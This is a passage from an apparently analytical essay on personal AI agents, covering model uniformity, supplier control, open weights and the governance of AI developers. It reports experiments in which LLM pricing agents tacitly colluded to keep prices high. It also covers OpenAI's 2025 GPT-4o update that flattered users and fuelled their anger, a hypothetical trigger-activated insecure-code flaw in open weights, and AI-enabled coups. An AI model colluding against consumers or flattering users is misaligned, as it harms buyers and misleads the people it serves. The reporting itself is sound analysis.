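Agreement might matter more on questions with many good answers than on exam questions with one correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real ones from chatbot users. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses with software that compares meanings, where a score near 1 means that two texts are nearly the same. A single model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with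 our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two responses to the same request will have a lot in common. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody collected human responses to the same requests, and without them these scores cannot show that a million people with agents would write more alike than a million people without agents.

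The original study's most memorable example is also weaker evidence of uniformity than it looks. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 750 responses from 15 models and found that 80.5% used the river, while the rest used many rarer comparisons. That is uniform, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so users can reduce the uniformity without waiting for the supplier to retrain the model.

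Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and a group of people to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some had an incentive to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and others to give a different one. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Two players choosing at random would match 27% of the time if they had fewer than four answers to choose from, and 3.5% of the time if they had about 29.

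Besides giving similar answers, the models changed their answers based on predictions of what a partner would choose, which is a simple form of coordination without communication. This could be useful to owners who want to act together, such as residents looking for a common demand to put to a factory. It would be a problem for people who need different answers, such as a thousand users who each ask for an uncrowded beach and are sent to the same four. Pairing different models and using settings that make a model's answers more random each narrowed the gap with humans, but neither closed it.

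### How much personal settings change

In these experiments the models knew nothing about the people they might work for. Ballestero and colleagues also gave models personas based on their human participants, and agreement fell. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested personas more thoroughly by comparing whole simulated populations with a human reference. Models given many different personas still produced answers that clustered together, and extra training aimed at personas didn't solve this. One training method narrowed the population further without making individual personas more faithful. Another made the answers more complex, but they covered even less of the human range.

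An agent that has worked for someone for two years has much more information about them than a short persona provides. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tested whether a user's profile helps because it comes from that user. Replacing it with another user's profile, matched for content, lowered the quality score only from 100.0 to 99.1. A more sensitive measure, how much the profile helped the model predict a reference text, fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token (a word or part of a word), so nearly 60% of that benefit remained. A profile from someone with nothing in common with the user would probably have done worse. Still, much of what looks like personal adaptation may be help that would suit many people equally well.

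The method of personalisation also matters. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared two methods on the same 50 invented users. One trained a small addition to the model's weights for each user, and the other left the weights alone and looked up the user's past records. The trained addition scored 47 percentage points higher at matching a user's style, but 90 points lower on a test about facts missing from the user's history. An ordinary chatbot's memory feature is closer to the look-up method, so it may give an agent a lot of information about its owner without much changing the agent's general manner.

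However, an agent that writes exactly like its owner could still recommend the same bad investment as everyone else's. None of these personalisation studies measured whether agents adapted to different people make different mistakes, as Ahn's investment firms would need them to. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by giving Kim and colleagues' questions to one model with a thousand different users' histories and measuring how much less correlated its errors become.

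Diversity would also have to survive updates. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model in which authors drift towards the style of their AI, which then learns from what they write. Two quantities matter. The first, λ, is how strongly authors conform to the AI's style, and the other, ρ, is how much of each update comes from the individual author. If ρ is zero, all the personal models converge on one style. If it is positive, they can stay distinct, and the differences between authors are larger than with a common model by a factor of

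1 / (1 − ρλ)

With both at 0.5, the differences are a third larger. The paper takes λ as given and does not explain why authors conform. If the supplier runs the updates, it also chooses ρ, so users would keep their variety only as long as the supplier allowed it.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

When agents that behave alike are sellers, buyers can end up paying more. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents saw all past prices but could not message each other. Their prices settled above the competitive level, and with one wording of the instructions the firms earned almost as much as a monopoly would.

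In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the much more capable GPT-5.2. The agents charged 1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92, but their profits rose by only 43% of the possible amount.

Rivals can earn more by keeping prices high, even without an agreement and even though each could win customers by charging less. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a market of four firms. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each firm earns 0.20 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep theirs unchanged earns 0.34. But if the others respond by cutting to the competitive price, every firm earns about 0.08 a round from then on. After three rounds, the firm that cut its price has earned 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50, compared with 0.60 if it had kept the monopoly price. Four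 agents that all expect this response can each decide, purely in their own owner's interest, not to cut the price. Customers then pay what a single owner of all four firms would charge, but without the agreement between firms that competition law generally requires.

Fish and colleagues found evidence of this reasoning in their agents. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and the cost of production. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did. This is good evidence of coordinated action, though the small price rise suggests that fear of price wars is only part of the explanation.

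The owners still had some influence. Agents charged less if their instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales. When one firm used this wording and its rival used the other, the firm with the lower prices made more profit. An owner may therefore have a selfish reason to undercut a rival, and this incentive normally undermines cartels. But the owners would have to realise that the wording matters, and even the more competitive wording led to prices above the competitive level.

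### Sellers with different models

Lee tested whether using different models prevents collusion. He took the cheapest models from four suppliers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33. In the table, 0% means the firms earned what they would under competition, and 100% means they earned what they would as a monopoly.

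| Models used by the four firms | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Runs near monopoly profit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 5 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 5 |
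| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 3 |

Having two suppliers instead of one did not reliably make the market more competitive. Gemini and Claude together came closer to a monopoly than either did alone. The market with all four models was close to competitive. It was the only combination in which mixing models had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests, and only on one of the two tests Lee used. Even this result may be due more to GPT's erratic pricing than to diversity. The GPT agents' prices kept drifting, and markets that included them settled in only 11 of 100 runs, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. In markets with only GPT agents, prices drifted above the monopoly level, and the firms lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition.

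Some of what looks like collusion here may only be habit. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. They lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped reacting. After that, a Gemini agent newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00. This hurt customers and also left each firm with less than half of the competitive profit, so a sensible cartel would not have chosen that price.

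The difference between habit and coordination matters for a large population. Economic theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, so the retaliation that sustains collusion among four firms would probably not work among a million people selling used goods. But if every copy of a model has the same habit of asking a particular opening price, the opening prices will match however many sellers use it.

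Collusion can also take forms that a regulator watching prices would miss. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of two products their firms would make, and they divided the market between themselves instead of competing in both products. Lee describes a later experiment of this kind by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different suppliers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

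The owner of the agent that raises prices does not necessarily gain the most. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept the price high, but the DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator who looked for the firm that led the price increase would find one that gained relatively little from it.

Ordinary people would sometimes benefit when agents collude, because they buy more often than they sell. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions between two agents that valued an item equally, so competition should have pushed the price up to that value. When their instructions stressed the benefit of paying less, the agents bid well below it, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. If tenants' agents did the same when bidding for flats, rents would fall and landlords would complain about collusion.

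These markets omit much of what happens in real ones, including changes to products, new entrants, and owners who revise the instructions after seeing the results. Some evidence from real markets is consistent with the experiments, however. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after two local competitors both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That software predates AI agents of this kind, and the study can't show how agents with a million different owners would behave.

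### Moving opinions as well as prices

No supplier directed the agents in any of these experiments, though one could have changed them without the researchers knowing. Lee collected his data on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a supplier had altered a model overnight. In one combination, Gemini with GPT, the firms' share of the gain from collusion rose from 5% on the first day to 65% on the second. Across eleven combinations, chance alone would produce at least one difference that unlikely about one time in nine, so it is not evidence of a secret update. But an owner who saw her agent's prices change like this would be no better able than Lee to tell whether the supplier had altered the model.

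A supplier could also direct AI systems through their owners, if a model's slant gradually changed what the owners wanted. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial that shows how researchers can study sustained use. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had access to either their earlier conversations, a summary of a survey they had filled in, or no information about them. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and much less with personalisation. Talking to the AI could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

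This is modest evidence of influence. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using an AI for five days from the effect of answering the same questions on five consecutive days. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per version to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but got about 330, so they may have missed smaller differences. They measured attitudes to AI and to advice, but a supplier that wanted power would care more about its users' politics.

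Akbulut and colleagues cite a political experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. Tailoring an AI's arguments to a person had only a small effect on how persuasive they were, compared with changing the model's size, its later training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions. If that holds for everyday use, a supplier would not need to know much about its users to influence them, because it can make the most effective changes for everybody at once.

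Deliberate persuasion in a short conversation is still very different from a slight slant in years of ordinary advice. To measure the effect of a slant, researchers would have to give each person one of two versions of a model that differ only in their slant, let them use it for months on their own affairs, and test their opinions again some time after they stop.

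## Observation: what holders of personal AI can and cannot control

A supplier could run such a trial on its own customers, since it decides which version of a model each of them gets. Most people use AI through an account with a supplier, and they usually can't refuse a new version or keep the old one. They would have more control if they kept their agent's memory and instructions themselves and rented only the model, and more still if they downloaded an open-weight model and ran it at home.

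### Three ways to hold an AI

A subscription gives its holder very little control. In early 2025, OpenAI's terms of use let customers own whatever ChatGPT wrote for them. But customers could not transfer their rights under the terms or try to find out how the model worked, and OpenAI could discontinue a service if it gave notice and refunded prepaid fees. *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) points out that suppliers also generally hide a model's reasoning, how it manages information between sessions and how it uses people's feedback.

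An agent with private memory divides control between its owner and the supplier. Suppose the translator keeps two years of correspondence on her own computer, and her agent sends the supplier's model only the passages it needs for each task. She can read and edit this memory, and connect it to a rival's model if the supplier raises its prices. But the supplier normally still receives every passage the model reads, and it decides how the model responds.

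The holder of a personal AI should probably keep its memory as text. A trained addition to the model's weights might match her style better, but it would only work with that model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the versions that customers have fine-tuned stop working on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own hardware has the most control, within the limits of a licence. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that Alibaba has used for many of its models, gives people an irrevocable right to use, change and share what they download. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models was narrower: companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and people living in the European Union got no licence to the models themselves. Meta could also end the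 licence of anyone who broke its terms, who then had to delete the model. Meta would have struggled to enforce these terms against someone with a copy on a home computer, so a person living in the EU could have had full control of the model without any right to use it.

| Who can … | Subscription | Agent with private memory on a supplier's model | Open-weight model on one's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
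| Inspect it | The supplier; the holder sees the answers | The holder can read the memory and instructions, but only the supplier can examine the model | The holder can examine the weights, but seldom the training data |
| Modify it | The supplier; the holder can adjust some settings | The holder can change the memory, instructions and tools, and the supplier can change the model | The holder, within the licence |
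| Transfer it | The holder needs the supplier's consent | The holder can move the memory but not the model | The holder, if the licence allows it |
| Update it | The supplier | The supplier updates the model, and the holder updates the rest | The holder decides whether to install a new version, but depends on a developer to make one |
| Withdraw it | The supplier | The supplier can withdraw the model, but the holder keeps the memory | The holder; the developer can end a licence but can't recall the copy |

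### An update to everyone's assistant

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and had done so for all free users by the next day, but paying users had to wait slightly longer.

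ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). This is an upper limit on the number who got the flawed update, because some will not have opened ChatGPT in the few days before OpenAI rolled it back. Users got the update automatically. Anyone who disliked it could switch to a rival, and paying customers could choose another OpenAI model, but nobody could keep the previous GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

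Users did have some influence on the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that its training had given too much weight to the thumbs-up ratings people give to individual answers. Many users had approved of a pleasant answer without choosing a model that would support a delusion. OpenAI reversed the update after other users complained, but both times the company decided how to act on its users' opinions.

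Central control also made the repair quick. If 500 million people had each owned a copy of the flawed model, many would probably have kept it for months, because people neglect updates and some would have enjoyed the flattery. But the flaw spread so fast because one company could update everyone's assistant within days. It had done so before. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

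### A model that people wanted back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning users. Many protested, some because they had become attached to the model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In late January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be roughly 800,000 people if the figure applied to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported a few months earlier.

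They could switch to a newer model or another supplier. Those with some technical skill could also reach versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the retirement date for the versions remaining there.

The protesters got about six more months with the model they liked. Their protest had real influence, but only because OpenAI was willing to give way. By the second withdrawal, most users had moved on.

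Businesses that build on the API get longer notice. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December, after which software that requests the model will get an error. Google instead planned to redirect requests for two of its older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. An agent's owner notices an error immediately. Redirection keeps the agent working, but its answers, speed and cost can change without the owner noticing.

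The change in cost can be large. Suppose an agent running on GPT-5 mini reads 100 million tokens and writes 20 million every month. At $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, it costs $65 a month. The same work would cost $200 on GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, or $20 on GPT-6 Luna, if that model is good enough for the job. The owner can choose either of those or switch to a rival, but she can't keep running the agent on GPT-5 mini for $65.

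### A contract between two other companies

People can also lose access to a model because of a contract they never signed. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several developers. In August 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, bought it for $60 billion. Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service because, it said, Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, but refused to supply any future models.

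Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. This figure leaves unclear how many people the cutoff threatened, because one user in twenty might have relied on OpenAI entirely, or every user might have used its models for one request in twenty. All of them could choose another developer's model within Cursor, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account. Popular AI (2026) cautioned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal account would not restore every feature, because some depend on models that Cursor supplies.

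Programmers kept their access. OpenAI extended the deadline when it came and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new one. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections for its models and their outputs. But Clubic notes that hardly anyone knows what these protections are, so programmers can't judge how likely another dispute is.

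Cursor was in a fairly strong position because it offered models from several developers. A tool that relied on OpenAI alone would have had to rebuild quickly or go out of business. Truell complained that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but OpenAI had not promised neutrality, since it could cancel if its customer changed owners.

Such a clause has a good reason behind it, since a supplier that expects a new owner to misuse a capable model needs some way to stop providing it. OpenAI wrote that Astra gave it a new level of responsibility. But the clause would also let a supplier harm a competitor. SpaceX competes with OpenAI, and outsiders cannot reliably tell how much caution or rivalry influenced the decision.

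### What a downloaded copy protects against

Cursor had also built one of its own models, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Moonshot went bankrupt, Cursor would still have its copy. A copy on a home computer protects an individual in the same way. No supplier can withdraw it, change it or raise its price, and its owner can keep her conversations private.

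It does not protect her against governments. Two committees of the US House of Representatives have proposed banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out. A business that wants federal contracts may therefore have to stop using a model, even though the model's developer has no way to take it back.

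The owner also needs suitable hardware. The size of the weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bits stored for each, divided by eight. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, needs about 70 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each reduces this to 17.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

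Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it has to read the active weights for every token it writes. This model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, or 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A laptop that reads 150 gigabytes a second could therefore write at most 100 tokens a second. If all 35 billion parameters were active, the limit would be below nine.

Raffel uses this model to argue that local AI is nearly good enough for most people's work. The model runs at useful speeds on a recent MacBook Pro and scores around the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model, on one index of benchmark results. He admits that setup is still too complicated, since users have to choose among many models, compressed versions and programs for running them. Many of the best open models are also far too big for a laptop. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and would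 need 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Someone who rents a server to run it depends on a supplier again, but can move the weights to another server if they have a dispute with that supplier.

Open-weight models also trail the best proprietary ones, by about six months according to some evidence Raffel cites, though estimates vary. The gap matters little for a simple tax form but more for a tenant whose landlord has the newest agent. The model that fits on her laptop is probably further behind than the best open one.

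An owner who wants a better model still depends on somebody else to publish one, and training one is expensive. Raffel notes that most of the best open-weight models come from rich companies, many of them Chinese, and worries that these companies will become less willing to release models as costs rise. He would like governments to pay for open models instead. Some groups also train models jointly over the internet, which could provide another source.

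An owner who has a model's weights can't necessarily find its flaws by inspecting them. She could look at all 35 billion numbers and not discover that the model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular company. Testing is easier than with a hosted model, because thousands of people can examine the same file and nobody can change it between tests. But the developer can't repair the copies that people already have, so an attacker who learns of a flaw can exploit it against everyone who hasn't installed a corrected version.

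### Where people get open models

How much variety local models add depends on which ones people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their earlier dominance of downloads to independent developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies. The paper suggests that the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models might be the start of a new consolidation.

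Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated software may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of developers who compress or adapt other people's models. These versions make the available models look more varied, but a thousand adaptations of one Qwen model could all share a flaw in the original.

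Most of these developers depend on Hugging Face, which the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy for $12.93 billion in September 2026. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to build on it or deploy models through it.

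Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who run their own models need chips. It also has a reason to favour models and software that work best on its chips, and could do so through small decisions, such as which models the site displays first or which hardware it supports soonest. Huang's promise doesn't mention most of these decisions, and whoever owns the site will make them.

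Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. Yet Huang writes that Delangue approached him about the company's future. Even if Delangue had good reasons, the site's independence had depended partly on his not changing his mind.

Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, but the sale may still fail or come with conditions. Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers.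 Such inquiries often lead to nothing, but a settlement could turn Huang's blog-post promise into an obligation that a court would enforce.

Even a badly biased Hugging Face would have less power over its users than OpenAI has over ChatGPT subscribers. Hugging Face could not delete models from its users' computers, and developers could publish new ones elsewhere. Users who left would mostly lose a convenient place to find and compare models, and programmers would have to change software that fetches models from the site. The site's owner would have more influence over newcomers, who tend to take whatever a catalogue recommends.

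### Agents that work only for their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar want to give users control of more than the weights. In their terms, a platform agent serves a company that stands between people and what they want, as search engines and online marketplaces do today. An agent advocate serves only its user, and could run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Meta's planned personal agents would fall between the two, because they would pursue their owners' goals but run on a model that Meta controls.

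Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform agents to dominate by default, since the big platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They fear that such an agent would know its user as well as a close friend does and use that to steer her towards whatever profits the platform. It could also limit what she does online by refusing requests that break the platform's rules. An advocate could instead weaken the platforms, for example by combining several social media feeds or running a group chat across rival messaging services.

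They set three conditions for agent advocates to succeed:

- People need broad access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own.
- Agents need open standards, both for safety and for working with one another and with different services.
- Regulators must stop platforms from shutting out competing agents, for instance by forbidding them to block agents from their websites.

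These conditions depend on one another. An open model that nobody could withdraw would have suited GPT-4o's admirers, but it would do little for someone whose agent stores its memory in a format no other service can read. Even if she could move the memory, her agent would be of limited use if airlines and banks refused to deal with it. The first condition also requires more than the ability to download a model. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform companies to use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from them, so they want democratic governments to develop public models.

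Effective agents may for some time need more computing power than people have at home, and it would be expensive for governments to provide it. If each agent cost $65 a month to run, as in the GPT-5 mini example, agents for 10 million people would cost $7.8 billion a year, excluding the cost of training models. At $20 a month, they would cost $2.4 billion a year. Governments could afford either sum, but they would have to keep paying as better models appeared, and many people might still prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient.

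Private companies could make agent advocates too, but Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar admit that such companies might later change direction and build platform agents. They might also sell themselves to a platform. Cursor and Hugging Face both let people choose models from many developers, and in 2026 they agreed to be sold to much larger companies. Open weights would limit the damage because another company could continue with the same model, though it would have to persuade users to move.

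The objections about safety are harder to answer. An agent that serves only its user will also serve a user who commits fraud. Raffel, who supports local models, worries about this because people can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and the model has no separate filter that a supplier controls. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies that campaign for open weights acknowledged in a July 2026 letter that developers have less control over models after releasing them, as Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports. However, they favoured targeted safeguards over broad restrictions.

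Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose that each agent carry credentials linking it to an accountable person or company, and that clearinghouses check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. They argue that, with suitable safeguards, agent advocates would be a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning that some people would be better off and nobody worse off. This claim is too strong, because a pensioner would be worse off if a fraudster robbed them using an agent that no supplier can switch off, when a hosted agent would have refused to help.

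The safeguards would also create new positions of power. They would work only if banks, shops and other agents refused to deal with agents that lacked credentials, and then whoever issued the credentials could exclude people from much of the economy. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar don't think clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would perform a single function. But payment networks also perform a single function, and a shop they refuse to serve is in serious trouble. Several competing clearinghouses would reduce this danger, although a fraudster could then look for the most careless one.

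Raffel doubts that anyone can make open models completely resistant to tampering, but suggests that researchers could make tampering require so much computing power that few criminals would bother. This would deter a small-time fraudster much better than a government or a rich criminal group. Developers could meanwhile publish the models that are good enough for everyday work and keep the most dangerous ones on their own servers. A six-month lag would help by giving people time to prepare for what the next open models will be able to do. But the tenant would still have to rent her agent from a supplier whenever she needed one as strong as her landlord's.

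## Observation: companies, founders and investors

The supplier that rents the agent to the tenant has its own owners, but most of them can't decide what the supplier does. At each of the main AI developers, far fewer people can choose the board than own shares.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the board | Source of that power | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each | Listed since 2012 |
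| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Shares with ten votes each | Listed in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | A right to appoint and remove directors | Filed confidentially in June 2026 without setting a date |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One special share | Listed on 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, runs it as a unit | Full ownership | Only the parent has listed shares |

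### Founders with extra votes

In 2025 Zuckerberg held about 13% of Meta's shares but about 61% of the votes, so he could outvote all other shareholders combined. The independent directors who are to review the safety of Meta's new models need his votes to keep their seats.

Musk has the same kind of control over SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI before going public. The policy researcher Whitehead explains in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that shares with ten votes each give Musk a clear majority of the votes. SpaceX also planned to use an exemption that lets controlled companies go without an independent board or pay committee.

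Investors who dislike such terms can normally refuse to buy, which lowers the share price and gives the founder a reason to offer better terms. Index funds can't refuse, because they have to hold whatever is in their index. Under a new Nasdaq rule, very large companies can enter the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Once SpaceX was in that index, funds that track it would have to buy the company's shares regardless of its voting rules.

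A founder's control can affect a model's answers even if nobody gives an order. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, xAI's chatbot at the time, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said the model did this to match its maker's views, and changed the model's instructions.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders, and its history shows how little a subsidiary can demand of its parent. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged the laboratory with its other main AI team in 2023. Demis Hassabis runs the combined unit and has great influence as its founder, but Alphabet can replace him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer ran the company in 2025 but together held just over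 half of its votes. Neither had a majority alone, so on Means's test they controlled Google DeepMind jointly.

### A foundation above OpenAI

OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors.

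The Foundation's 26% stake has probably shrunk since. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so the new investors got about 14% of the company. If the Foundation acquired no further shares, its stake fell to about 22%. This affects its income but not its control, because its right to choose directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

Whitehead doubts that the Foundation uses this right independently. Many people sit on both boards, and many of them joined after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in 2023, so she thinks power increasingly lies with him. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the stake's value at the end of 2025. The directors who might have to halt a profitable product are therefore also responsible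 for a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

Public investors may soon own shares in OpenAI too. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not decided on the timing and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

### Five days in November 2023

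OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that governed the whole organisation, including the subsidiary that ran ChatGPT. Four of the board's six members voted for the dismissal and needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion since 2019 according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026), had no seat on the board and no vote.

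By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

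The threat was credible because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to much of its technology. Engineers who leave a developer normally lose access to its weights and chips, but these engineers could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. Microsoft also needed them to make full use of its licence. Together, the engineers and Microsoft overrode the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal, concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its broad discretion to remove Altman, although his conduct had not required it.

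The board won some concessions. Altman came back without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and he accepted the investigation. But the board had weakened its position by explaining so little. Employees had almost no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and their financial interest, as many were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. A board that published proof of a serious danger might keep enough staff to carry on. But anyone who tries to stop a successful AI developer will usually be asking its employees and investors to give up a lot of money.

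*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI could remove checks like the employees' refusal, though in this case the employees defeated the board that was supposed to supervise the company. If AI systems did most of the engineering, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a mass walkout. A chief executive who controlled those systems could also defy the board with very few human allies.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

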